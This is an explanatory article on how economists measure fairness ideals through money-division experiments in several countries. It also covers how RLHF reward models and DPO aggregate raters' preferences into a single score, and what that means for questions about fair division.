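# Different fairness ideals among raters, and whether one reward model can represent them

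## What are fairness ideals, and what does a reward model do with people's judgements?

A fairness ideal is a person's view of what a fair division is, apart from their self-interest and their beliefs about the facts. Economists study fairness ideals by having people divide real money. Fairness ideals also matter for language models, because developers often train these models on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Some questions people ask an assistant are about dividing things fairly, and the people who compare the answers may disagree about what is fair.

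Suppose two workers did the same job, but one received 6 dollars and the other received nothing. Someone asks an AI assistant whether to split the money between them. In one version, a lottery decided who got the 6 dollars, and in the other, the money went to the more productive worker. Moving money between the workers doesn't change the total in either version.

The workers and the money come from an experiment in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism* (Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2020), which did not include the assistant. The researchers recruited workers on an online labour market, paired them, and assigned all of each pair's earnings to one worker. A spectator, meaning a participant with no stake in the result, could then redistribute the earnings between the two in steps of one dollar. The workers did not know beforehand what the job would pay, so a spectator had no reason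 to suppose that people tried harder in one version than in the other.

### Three answers to the same question

An egalitarian thinks equal shares are fair whatever caused the inequality, and so gives each worker 3 dollars in both versions. A meritocrat accepts inequality due to performance or choice, but not luck. They therefore split the money equally after the lottery, but favour the more productive worker when performance decided who got the money. A libertarian accepts the existing distribution even when it is due to luck, and so leaves the 6 dollars where they are in both versions.

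| Fairness ideal | A lottery decided | Performance decided |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| Meritocratic | 3 and 3 | more for the more productive worker: 4 and 2, 5 and 1, or 6 and 0 |
| Libertarian | 6 and 0 | 6 and 0 |

In the performance version, Almås and colleagues require only that a meritocrat give the more productive worker more than the other, so two meritocrats can disagree about the amount. A single answer seldom shows which ideal a person holds. Someone who chooses 3 and 3 after the lottery may be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and someone who chooses 6 and 0 in the performance version may be a meritocrat or a libertarian.

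Almås and colleagues connect the label "libertarian" with the principle of non-interference in libertarian political philosophy, but they agree with a referee that in their experiment it amounts to finding the existing distribution fair. The label describes only people's choices in these experiments, so someone called libertarian for leaving lottery winnings as they are may hold any view about taxes or the state.

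An earlier experiment, *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (Cappelen, Hole and colleagues, 2007), used slightly different categories. It distinguished strict egalitarians, libertarians and liberal egalitarians, and defined each ideal by a formula for dividing what two people had produced by investing money. The liberal egalitarian is close to the meritocrat but differs in principle, because a liberal egalitarian holds people responsible only for what they control. If one worker was faster because of a natural gift, a strict liberal egalitarian could object to paying that worker more for it, while a meritocrat who rewards performance as such would not.

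The same experiment shows why the definition of a fairness ideal sets self-interest aside. Participants divided money between themselves and another person, and Cappelen and colleagues modelled each proposal as a compromise between what the person thought fair and the wish to have more. In this model, two people with the same ideal can make different offers because one cares less about being fair. A person who gives no weight to fairness keeps everything, so their ideal can't be inferred from the offer. A spectator isn't tempted to keep the money, and neither is someone who compares an assistant's answers about two strangers.

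People with the same fairness ideal can still disagree about the facts. Two meritocrats can disagree about a real pay gap because one attributes it to hard work and the other to luck. Almås and colleagues raise this as one possible reason why countries redistribute different amounts even if their citizens have the same ideal. The question about the two workers states the cause, so disagreement about the answer is more likely to be about fairness.

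Fairness ideals are distinct from algorithmic fairness, the research field that studies whether a system treats groups of people equally. For example, a study might test whether a lending model turns down creditworthy applicants from one ethnic group more often than those from another. A language model could pass every such test, and its developer would still have to decide what the model should say about the 6 dollars.

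### How raters' choices become scores

Training on people's judgements is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three steps: collecting feedback, fitting a reward model, and optimising the policy. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over answers.

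In the feedback step, a rater reads a prompt and two answers and says which is better. For the lottery version, one answer might recommend 3 dollars each and the other leaving the money alone. Many interfaces also let the rater mark how strong the preference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale that forces a choice. Developers commonly discard the strength and keep only which answer the rater chose. Meta used the strength as an extra term in training its Llama 2 models, but removed the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

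A binary record of this kind doesn't include the rater's reasons, so an egalitarian and a meritocrat who both prefer the equal split after the lottery leave identical entries in the dataset. The rater may not even think the chosen answer is right, since, as Lambert points out, it only has to be better than the alternative on the screen. If a meritocrat in the performance version has to choose between a 3-3 split and an answer that gives everything to the less productive worker, they will pick the 3-3 split. The dataset then records a choice of equal shares by someone who thinks equal shares are unfair in that situation.

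The spectators in the experiments divided money between real workers and did not compare a chatbot's answers, so it is an inference that raters bring the same ideals to their work. The inference is plausible, because a rater comparing answers to a question about the two workers judges the same thing that a spectator decides. But raters often work for pay under detailed written instructions, and Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow those instructions or their own values. The selection of raters may also matter. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI described choosing raters for their agreement with its researchers' judgements, which could make some ideals less common among raters before any training starts.

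The next step turns the choices into scores. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, as the prevalent way to do this. Each answer has a score, written r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

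If the equal split scores 2 and leaving the money alone scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that a rater picks the equal split. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same chance, because the formula uses only the difference between them. More generally, *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) states that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt. We cannot tell from the comparisons whether an equal split is "better" after a lottery than after a contest of performance.

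The reward model is what supplies these scores for answers that no rater has seen. Developers usually build it from a language model that can already follow instructions, adding a small final layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer together. They then adjust the model so that the choices in the dataset become as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry formula. For each comparison the quantity to minimise is

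$$-\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}).$$

With the scores of 2 and 1 above, this loss is about 0.31 when the rater chose the equal split and about 1.31 when the rater chose to leave the money alone. A choice that the current scores make unlikely produces a larger loss and changes the scores more. Lambert reports that OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for the reward model behind InstructGPT, the 2022 model whose training recipe many others copied.

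Because the prompt is part of the input, a reward model can score the same recommendation differently in the two versions. It could learn to score the equal split highest after a lottery and a 4 and 2 split highest where performance decided, as a meritocrat would. In the standard set-up, however, the input doesn't include the rater's identity. Casper and colleagues write the standard formalism with one human who has one reward function, and warn that it departs from reality in several ways. The formula allows for choices that go against the scores, but Kaufmann and colleagues interpret these as the choices of a noisy or unreliable judge. When developers pool many raters, the calculation therefore treats a principled disagreement the same way as a slip of attention.

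### How the scores shape the policy

In the last step the policy writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with higher scores. Left to itself, this process can go wrong. The reward model has seen only a limited range of text, and a policy that wanders outside that range may collect high scores for bad answers. Developers therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, usually the language model as it stood before this step. In the notation common to Lambert and Rafailov and colleagues, training looks for the policy π that maximises

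$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

on average over the prompts. Here x is the prompt, y an answer, and π with the subscript "ref" the starting model. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To compute it, one takes the answers that the new policy writes and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was at the start. The result is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes large if the new policy often writes things that the starting model would almost never have written. Rafailov and colleagues give a second reason for the penalty besides the reward model's limited range, which is that it preserves variety and keeps the policy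 from collapsing onto single high-scoring answers.

The number β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the starting model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that only two answers are possible in the lottery version, that the starting model gives each of them half the time, and that the equal split scores one point more. With β at 1, the trained policy recommends the equal split 73 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, it does so more than 99.9 percent of the time. The raters' comparisons and the scores are the same in both calculations, so how often users see the lower-scoring answer depends heavily on a setting that the developer picks.

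RLHF is now only one part of this stage of training. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Questions about fair division don't have checkable answers, so they fall to the part of training that uses preferences. Some of those preferences now come from other AI models instead of people, and the leading developers do not publish the proportions. The basic method is still standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, teaches Bradley-Terry reward modelling and KL-penalised training as the core of RLHF.

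Some methods skip the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced. They rearranged the expression for the best policy so that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores. This lets one train the policy directly on the raters' comparisons, raising the probability of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO keeps the KL penalty, which is built into the comparison with the starting model. DPO also keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption and fits one implicit set of scores to everyone's choices, just as an explicit reward model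 does. A few later variants loosen the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert describes one of them, identity preference optimisation, as a move away from Bradley-Terry to guard against overfitting to noisy comparisons.

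## How do experiments identify fairness ideals, and how common is each?

Economists identify fairness ideals by recording how people divide money in situations where the ideals imply different divisions. In some experiments, people divide money between themselves and someone else, and researchers use a statistical model to separate what they think is fair from how much they want for themselves. In others, spectators divide money between two strangers. Both kinds of experiment have found substantial numbers of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians, but the proportions vary widely depending on who takes part.

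### Students dividing what they had produced

In many early experiments on fairness, participants divided money that nobody had earned. Almost everyone agrees that an equal split is fair in that case, so the results can't show which ideal people hold. In their 2007 experiment, Cappelen and colleagues avoided this problem by having participants produce the money first.

The participants were 96 first-year students at the Norwegian School of Economics and Business Administration. Each received 300 Norwegian kroner, about 50 US dollars. A random draw gave each student either a low rate of return, which doubled whatever they invested, or a high rate, which quadrupled it. The students then chose to invest 0, 100 or 200 kroner in each of two separate games, up to 300 in total, and kept whatever they did not invest. The amount an investment produced therefore depended on both the student's choice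 of how much to invest and their luck in the rate of return.

In each game, the student was paired with one other participant. Both learned the other's investment, rate of return and result, and both proposed a division of the total. At the end, a random draw picked one of the student's two games and one of the two proposals in it, and the students received the amounts in that proposal. An accounting office paid them using anonymous codes, so the researchers could not tell what any student had earned.

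Let q₁ be the amount that person 1 invested and a₁ their rate of return, so that person 1 produced a₁q₁. The two people together produced X. The ideals then give person 1 these fair shares:

$$m^{\text{strict egalitarian}} = \frac{X}{2} \qquad m^{\text{liberal egalitarian}} = \frac{q_1}{q_1+q_2}\,X \qquad m^{\text{libertarian}} = a_1 q_1$$

A strict egalitarian divides the total equally, regardless of investments and rates. A liberal egalitarian divides it in proportion to what each person invested, so the rates don't affect the shares. A libertarian gives each person what they produced. The table applies the formulas to four examples, in kroner.

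| Person 1 | Person 2 | Total | Strict egalitarian share for person 1 | Liberal egalitarian | Libertarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| invests 200, quadrupled | invests 200, quadrupled | 1,600 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| invests 200, doubled | invests 100, doubled | 600 | 300 | 400 | 400 |
| invests 200, quadrupled | invests 200, doubled | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 800 |
| invests 200, quadrupled | invests 100, doubled | 1,000 | 500 | 667 | 800 |

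If the two people have the same investment and the same rate, all the ideals recommend the same split, so the proposal doesn't show which ideal the proposer holds. This was true of 44 of the 190 usable proposals. In 50 proposals only the investments differed, which separates strict egalitarians from everyone else, and in 54 only the rates differed, which separates libertarians from everyone else. Both differed in the remaining 42, where the ideals can usually be told apart unless the two people produced the same amount. For example, if person 1 doubles 200 kroner and person 2 quadruples 100, each has produced 400, so a libertarian and a strict egalitarian recommend the same split.

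Researchers can learn the ideals from how offers change with the investments and the rates, but not from the average offer. Under each ideal, the fair offers of the two people add up to the total, so their average is always half of it. In the last row of the table, a libertarian would offer 200 kroner as person 1 and 800 as person 2, a liberal egalitarian would offer 333 and 667, and a strict egalitarian would offer 500 in either position. The average is 500 in all three cases.

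### Separating the ideal from self-interest

The students had their own money at stake, and most of them took more than any ideal would allow. The average offer was 27 percent of the total, and 31 percent of the offers left the other person with nothing. Cappelen and colleagues therefore assume that a person who keeps the amount y gets the utility

$$V = \gamma\, y \;-\; \varphi\,\frac{(y-m)^2}{2X}$$

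Here m is the share that the person considers fair for themselves, γ is the value they put on money and φ is the weight they put on fairness. The second term is zero for someone who keeps exactly their fair share. It grows with the square of the deviation, so taking 200 kroner too much costs four times as much utility as taking 100 too much. If the best choice is not to keep everything, it is

$$y^{*} = m + \frac{\gamma X}{\varphi}$$

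People thus keep what they think is fair plus an extra amount, and the extra amount shrinks as they care more about fairness.

Under this formula, people with different fairness ideals can make the same proposal. Suppose person 1 in the last row of the table keeps 800 of the 1,000 kroner. They may be a libertarian who takes exactly what they produced, or a strict egalitarian who takes 300 more than they think fair. A second game can distinguish the two. Suppose person 1 now invests 100 kroner, which become 400, and is paired with someone who has produced 800. The libertarian would keep 400 of the 1,200 kroner, while the egalitarian would keep 960, which is half plus the same extra 30 percent of the total.

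Two proposals per student are still too few to sort individuals reliably, especially as 75 of the 96 offered less than every ideal required. The researchers instead estimated what share of the whole group held each ideal, using a finite mixture model. Such a model treats the group as a blend of a few types without knowing who belongs to which. For each student i, one calculates how probable that student's proposals would be if they were a strict egalitarian, and does the same for the other ideals. Each calculation averages over the possible values of φ, because nobody observes how much a given student cares about fairness. It also adds random noise to the utilities, of the kind that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula when there are only two options. The probability of the student's proposals is then the weighted sum

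$$L_i = \lambda_{SE}\,L_i^{SE} + \lambda_{LE}\,L_i^{LE} + \lambda_{L}\,L_i^{L}$$

where each λ is the share of students with that ideal. The estimates are the values that make the proposals of all the students together as probable as possible. A mixture of reward models has the same structure, with groups of raters in place of groups of students.

| Ideal | Estimated share | Standard error | Log likelihood without this ideal |
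|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 43.5% | 9.0 points | −368.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 38.1% | 8.8 points | −367.0 |
| Libertarian | 18.4% | 6.6 points | −350.7 |

The last column tests whether the model needs all of the ideals. It uses the log likelihood, which measures how probable the model makes the data, with values closer to zero being better. The log likelihood is −337.6 with all the ideals included. Leaving out libertarians, the smallest group, lowers it by 13, which makes the students' proposals about half a million times less probable. Adding a type never worsens the fit, but 13 is far more than the improvement of about 2 that a conventional significance test requires. The evidence that each ideal exists among these students is therefore strong.

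The evidence on the exact proportions is much weaker. The estimated share of strict egalitarians is 43.5 percent, but with a standard error of 9 points it could plausibly lie anywhere between about 26 and 61 percent, so it isn't clear that they outnumbered the liberal egalitarians. Only 27 percent of the offers were exactly equal splits, far below the estimated share. In the model, the difference comes mainly from strict egalitarians who kept more than half for themselves out of self-interest. For a student with the median concern for fairness who thinks 1,000 kroner should be split equally, the model's best offer is 350.

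Students could also have adopted whichever ideal favored them in each game. On average, this would have let them justify keeping 59 percent of the total in games where the ideals disagreed, compared with 50 percent where they agreed. The students asked for 73 percent and 71 percent, respectively, and the difference was not statistically significant. Some may have chosen their ideals to fit their interests, but there is little sign that many did.

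### Spectators in the United States and Norway

Much of this statistical work is unnecessary if the person who divides the money can't keep any of it. In the model that Almås and colleagues used for their 2020 study, a spectator who can move money for free chooses the division they consider fair. But because spectators give up nothing for their principles, this simpler design can't measure how strongly they would hold to those principles against their own interest.

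The researchers recruited 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway. The samples were largely representative by age, gender and region but included too many people with higher education. Each spectator decided about one real pair of workers and was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the experiment, called treatments. The luck and merit treatments are the lottery and performance versions of the question about the 6 dollars. In the efficiency treatment, a lottery had also decided who got the money, but the winner lost two dollars for every dollar the other worker gained, so an equal split left them with 2 dollars each.

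Spectators in the merit treatment knew which worker was more productive but not by how much, so they could not make pay proportional to output. They also knew that the workers would never learn who had started with the money, and therefore had no reason to worry about disappointing a winner. In a follow-up with 1,340 new spectators and only the luck treatment, the researchers told some spectators that the workers did know, which hardly changed the spectators' choices.

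Each spectator made only one choice, which is seldom enough to show a person's ideal. The researchers therefore compared the groups, which random assignment had made alike on average:

- The share of egalitarians is the percentage who split the money equally in the merit treatment.
- The share of libertarians is the percentage who left everything with the lottery winner in the luck treatment.
- The share of meritocrats is the percentage who gave more to the more productive worker in the merit treatment, minus the percentage who gave more to the lottery winner in the luck treatment.

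The subtraction removes people who would favour a lottery winner as well as a productive worker, because they are not meritocrats. If some people accept inequality from luck but reject inequality from performance, the subtraction underestimates the share of meritocrats.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split equally in the luck treatment | 53.5% | 78.4% |
| Split equally in the merit treatment | 15.3% | 35.6% |
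| **Estimated ideals** | | |
| Egalitarian | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| None of these | about 18% | about 8% |

In the United States, equal splits were 38 points more common after a lottery than after a contest of performance. The estimate of 37.5 percent meritocrats is slightly lower because a few spectators gave the larger amount to the worker who had started with nothing. The way the shares are calculated also implies that nearly everyone in the last row moved some of the money but left the lottery winner ahead, for instance by choosing 4 and 2. Unlike libertarians, these people offset the effects of luck, but only partly.

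The share of egalitarians was more than twice as high in Norway as in the United States, while the share of libertarians was more than twice as high in the United States. Meritocrats were the largest group in both countries, and their shares did not differ significantly. *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022), a later review, suggests that the United States seems especially meritocratic when people fail to distinguish meritocrats from libertarians, since both accept that a more productive worker earns more.

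The cost of redistribution had little effect on how many spectators split the money equally. In the United States, 58.1 percent did so when it destroyed 2 of the 6 dollars, slightly more than when redistribution was free. In Norway, the share fell from 78.4 percent when redistribution was free to 76.0 percent when it was costly. Most spectators who objected to the lottery result were willing to accept this loss to correct it, though the money was not their own.

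Almås and colleagues also compared political groups, measuring inequality with the Gini coefficient. For two people, this is the difference between their incomes divided by the total, so it is 0 for an equal split and 1 if one person has everything. American conservatives chose divisions with an average coefficient of 0.51 across the treatments, compared with 0.40 for other Americans. In Norway the figures were 0.32 and 0.19, so Norwegian conservatives accepted less inequality than non-conservative Americans.

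Spectators who accepted more inequality in the experiment were also more likely to say that society should not equalise incomes. This suggests that their choices reflect more than a reaction to an unusual task.

If we assume that raters in these countries resemble the spectators, what they disagree about would depend on the country. American raters would split almost evenly over whether to share a lottery prize equally, while most Norwegian raters would favour it. If the prize were won on performance instead, only a minority in either country would consider equal shares the fair division, but that minority would be much larger in Norway.

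### Why the shares from 2007 and 2020 are not comparable

The 2007 experiment found 43.5 percent strict egalitarians among Norwegian students, and the 2020 study found 35.6 percent egalitarians among Norwegian adults. The studies defined their labels differently and put different participants in different roles, so the lower figure is not evidence that egalitarianism declined.

Liberal egalitarians in the 2007 study reward investment, which was purely a choice, while meritocrats in the 2020 study reward productivity, which may depend partly on talent. A liberal egalitarian who believes that fast workers are mostly gifted might split the money equally in the 2020 study's merit treatment, and the researchers would then count them as an egalitarian.

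The two studies also define libertarians differently. In 2007, a libertarian let people keep what they had produced, and luck only multiplied an investment they had chosen to make. In 2020, a libertarian let the winner of a lottery keep the whole amount. Someone could easily accept lucky returns on an investment and still object to a pure lottery. The 2007 model also assigned everyone to one of its ideals, so the shares had to add up to 100 percent, while the 2020 method left about 13 percent of spectators across the two countries unclassified.

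Even descriptions of the spectator experiments differ in whom they call libertarian. The 2020 article counts only spectators who leave everything with the lottery winner. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues describe libertarians as everyone who accepts inequality caused by luck. That broader definition would also include the American spectators who let the winner keep 4 or 5 dollars, so the same choices would put the libertarian share at about 46 percent instead of 29. Almost no one would remain in the category of people who fit none of the ideals.

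### Sixty countries

*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025), which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in September 2026, reports a spectator experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. These countries have about 80 percent of the world's population, according to *Luck or merit?*, AlphaGalileo's press release on the published article. Neither the United States nor Norway, both rich Western countries, is close to the upper extreme in accepting inequality from luck.

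Gallup ran the experiment in 2018 as part of its World Poll. Draft slides by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2020), also called *Fairness Across the World*, describe samples of at least 1,000 people per country, with more than 3,600 in China and 3,000 in India. The treatments were the same as before, but spectators had fewer options. In the American version, they could leave the money at 6 and 0, change it to 4.50 and 1.50, or split it equally. In other countries, the researchers adjusted the amounts to local prices.

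Across all the countries, the cause of the inequality again mattered far more than the cost of reducing it. In the 2020 draft, the average Gini coefficient was 0.26 higher in the merit treatment than in the luck treatment, while introducing a cost of redistribution raised it by only 0.05. Countries differed greatly, and Almås and colleagues attribute the differences largely to disagreement about luck. The meritocratic view is most common in the Western world, while the libertarian and egalitarian views have substantial support in many countries.

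The draft slides rank the countries by how much inequality spectators accepted after a lottery. Norway is lowest and China highest, with Vietnam and India just below China. The United States is 28th lowest, close to the middle, but in the merit treatment American spectators accepted more inequality than those in all but three countries. Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* quotes Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, as saying that Norway is meritocratic, not egalitarian. Norwegians object strongly to inequality from luck, but many accept it when one person has performed better.

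In China and India, by contrast, most people opposed redistributing gains that came from luck, according to AlphaGalileo. If this means they left all the money with the lottery winner, more than half the people in each country count as libertarian, compared with 29 percent in the earlier American sample. Science Norway also reports that the libertarian view was most common in these two countries. Meritocrats must be rare there, because their estimated share depends on how much choices change between the luck and merit treatments, and the draft slides show this change was smallest in India and China.

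Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*, a newspaper column about the 2025 working paper, says that 35 to 40 percent of people in China and parts of East Asia accept inequality from luck. This is hard to reconcile with the majority reported in the press release, which covers the published version and quotes its first author. A separate survey, also covered by Science Norway, classifies about 20 percent of Chinese respondents as libertarian, but it uses the term for people who think the government should not redistribute income at all, which is a view about policy rather than a choice about two workers.

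The experiment may also overstate how many people in China hold a libertarian ideal. *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?* (Belguise, Huang and Mo, 2023) found that students at elite Chinese universities left the starting split alone more often than French students did, even when that split was nearly equal. Some of the Chinese students may have done so because they were reluctant to interfere, not because they thought the winner deserved the money.

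The results suggest that where a company recruits its raters could matter a great deal for questions about luck. A mostly Norwegian pool and a mostly Chinese one might favour opposite answers to the lottery question. They would be closer on the performance question, since people in most countries accept considerable inequality when it reflects performance.

### Americans in different samples

The mix of ideals also varies within a country. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2026) compared MBA students at Cornell University, whom they regard as members of a future elite, with four samples meant to represent the American population. These samples came from the American half of the 2020 study, Cohn and colleagues (2023), Harrs and Sterba (2025), and an earlier study of their own that used the Survey of Consumer Expectations. They estimated the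 share of people holding each ideal in the same way for every sample.

| Sample | Egalitarian | Meritocratic | Libertarian | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of Consumer Expectations | 8.6% | 36.7% | 39.8% | 15.0% |
| Almås and colleagues, United States | 15.3% | 37.5% | 29.4% | 17.7% |
| Cohn and colleagues | 17.5% | 60.3% | 12.8% | 9.4% |
| Harrs and Sterba | 14.6% | 45.2% | 8.7% | 31.5% |
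| Preuss and colleagues, MBA students | 9.9% | 22.6% | 23.2% | 44.3% |

The estimated share of libertarians ranges from 9 to 40 percent across samples of the general population, which is much more variation than chance would produce. The studies recruited people differently and did not all offer the same choices. Harrs and Sterba, for example, used an online panel and let spectators move up to 4 dollars in steps of 10 cents. Any one study's percentage is therefore a less certain estimate for Americans as a whole than its standard error suggests.

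A comparison within one study avoids this problem. Cohn and colleagues also sampled households in the top 5 percent by income or wealth. Preuss and colleagues calculate that 25 percent of this group were libertarians and 9 percent egalitarians, compared with 13 and 17 percent in the same study's general sample. Meritocrats made up about 60 percent of both groups. Because the procedure was the same for both, this is stronger evidence that the choice of participants changes the mix of ideals.

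The MBA students differ from the general population mainly in that more of them fit none of the ideals. The unclassified share is 44.3 percent, which is well above the average of 19 percent in the general samples, even with a large standard error of 8 points. The 271 students came from two cohorts and took part at the end of mandatory classes. Each decided about three pairs of workers, one for each treatment, in random order. The shares in the table use only the first decision, to match the other studies.

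These students do not seem to have answered carelessly. They spent as long on their decisions as the others and were no more likely to fail an attention check. Undergraduate business students at Cornell made unclassified choices at a similar rate.

Each student decided about several pairs, so the researchers could also check whether a student's choices together fitted an ideal. For 49 percent of students, they fitted none. The most common pattern in this group was to redistribute more after a lottery than after a contest of performance, but without splitting the money equally after the lottery. For example, a student might choose $4 and $2 after the lottery and $6 and $0 after the contest. Preuss and colleagues call these students "moderates", and they made up about a fifth of all participants. The moderates chose whole-dollar amounts, which were also available to spectators in the 2020 study,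 so the finer 50-cent steps in the MBA experiment do not explain the pattern.

The remaining unclassified students shared no single pattern. The largest subgroup moved the same intermediate amount whether luck or performance had decided the outcome. Three reward functions, one for each standard ideal, would not accurately represent this subgroup or the moderates.

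## Do a person's choices reveal a lasting fairness ideal?

People's choices about dividing money reveal something lasting about what they consider fair, but a few choices don't reliably show which ideal a particular person holds. The proportions of egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians in a population seem to change slowly. Individuals change category much more often, and it is hard to tell whether they have changed their minds or the experiment misclassified them.

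These findings are compatible because the share of people holding each ideal can stay the same while individuals switch between ideals. Suppose that 20 of 100 people switch from the meritocratic to the egalitarian ideal over a year and another 20 switch the other way. The shares are unchanged, although 40 people now hold a different ideal. People can also be classified under a different ideal while keeping their rank in how much inequality they accept. If everyone accepts a little less inequality than last year, the ranking stays the same, but some people near a boundary between ideals will have crossed it.

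### The same questions a week later

In *Just Cheap Talk?*, Hufe and Weishaar (2025) asked 1,602 American adults to divide earnings between pairs of people. Respondents saw a table of each person's gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and current earnings, then used a slider to set the division they preferred. Each respondent answered five to nine of these questions. A week later, the researchers invited them to another survey, which mixed three of the same questions with new ones to make people less likely to copy their earlier answers. About 44 percent took part again.

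For each person who returned, Hufe and Weishaar correlated the three original answers with the three repeated ones. The average correlation was 0.56. In the simplest model of measurement, an answer is the sum of a lasting part and random noise, and the correlation between two answers equals the lasting part's share of the variance. Under this model, 56 percent of the variance lasted for a week and the other 44 percent was noise. Because noise affects both answers, the first would predict only about 31 percent of the variance in the second (0.56 squared). This noise could include inattention, slips of the slider and real changes of mind, which a single retest can't separate.

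The median correlation was 0.91, much higher than the average, but three questions are too few to measure one person's consistency well. More than 65 percent of respondents reached a correlation of 0.5, compared with about a third expected if everyone had answered at random.

These correlations show that people answered the questions similarly in both weeks, but not that people differ from one another in lasting ways. If every respondent thought that someone who works 59 hours a week should earn far more than someone who works 5, and that two people with similar hours should earn about the same, they would all give the same pattern of answers in both weeks. Each would then have a high correlation, even though they all agreed. A person's correlation can also be high even if the overall amount of inequality they accept changes. Someone who chose gaps of $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000 in the first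 week and $100, $200 and $300 in the second would have a correlation of 1.

Testing whether people keep their rank requires comparing different people's answers to the same question. Hufe and Weishaar also report these correlations, which range from 0.33 to 0.41. So on any one question, only about a third to two fifths of the variation between people lasted even a week. Averaging several answers from each person should give a more reliable measure, as long as the questions measure the same thing.

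Few respondents were consistently egalitarian or libertarian. Hufe and Weishaar counted people as egalitarians if they divided the earnings equally in every question, give or take five percentage points, with one exception allowed. Libertarians had to leave the earnings as they were, with the same tolerance. Among respondents who were asked only hypothetical questions, about 2 percent were egalitarians and 9 percent were libertarians. The remaining 89 percent took intermediate positions, and their divisions depended on the details of the case. Many of them may be meritocrats, since respondents generally took working hours and education into account, but the category includes everyone who didn't fit the other two. Even allowing two exceptions and a tolerance of ten points left 70 percent of respondents in this category.

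These shares are far below the 15 percent egalitarians and 29 percent libertarians that Almås and colleagues estimated for the United States. The newer study's descriptions were more detailed, which gave people more reasons to depart from a simple rule. Almås and colleagues also observed only one choice per person. Some people who split the money equally once would not do so every time, so fewer people qualify when researchers require consistency across more choices.

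Hufe and Weishaar also tested whether people answer differently when their choices could have consequences. They told a randomly selected group that one of the people described was real, and that one respondent's decision would set this person's pay for a month, between $500 and $5,700. This had no significant effect on how respondents divided the earnings. Raters of AI answers usually judge imagined cases too, so the result gives some reason to think they would judge real ones similarly. But the evidence is limited because each respondent had only a tiny chance of deciding anyone's pay.

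### Three months and three years

Researchers have run retests over longer periods for a related trait, how much of their own money people will give up to raise or lower someone else's income. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) tested university students in Zurich in February 2010 and again in May. In each session, the students chose 117 times between two ways to split money with another person. In some cases, the other person had first treated them kindly or unkindly.

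The researchers analysed the choices with a finite mixture model, the method that Cappelen and colleagues used in 2007, but did not specify in advance what the types would be like. A model with three types fitted best:

- Strong altruists, about 40 percent of the students, would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when they themselves had more.
- Moderate altruists, about half of the students, would pay 15 cents.
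- Behindness-averse students, about 10 percent, disliked having less than the other person and would then pay 78 cents to take a dollar away from them.

Of the 160 students in the analysis, 121 (76 percent) fell into the same type in both sessions. If the two classifications were unrelated, only about 42 percent would have matched, and even that many only because two types cover most of the students. The students' types were therefore fairly stable over three months. The analysis left out 14 students whose choices were too inconsistent to estimate, which probably makes the group look somewhat more stable than it was.

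Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, surveyed the same 467 Swiss adults in 2017 and 2020. Each of the twelve questions offered seven ways to divide money between the respondent and a stranger. The researchers then used a clustering algorithm to group people with similar answers. They made no assumptions about people's motives when forming the groups, and interpreted the groups afterwards.

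| Type | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse: pays to make payoffs equal, even by lowering the other person's | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| Altruistic: pays to raise the other person's payoff but not to lower it | 42.0% | 38.8% |
| Predominantly selfish | 9.9% | 16.1% |

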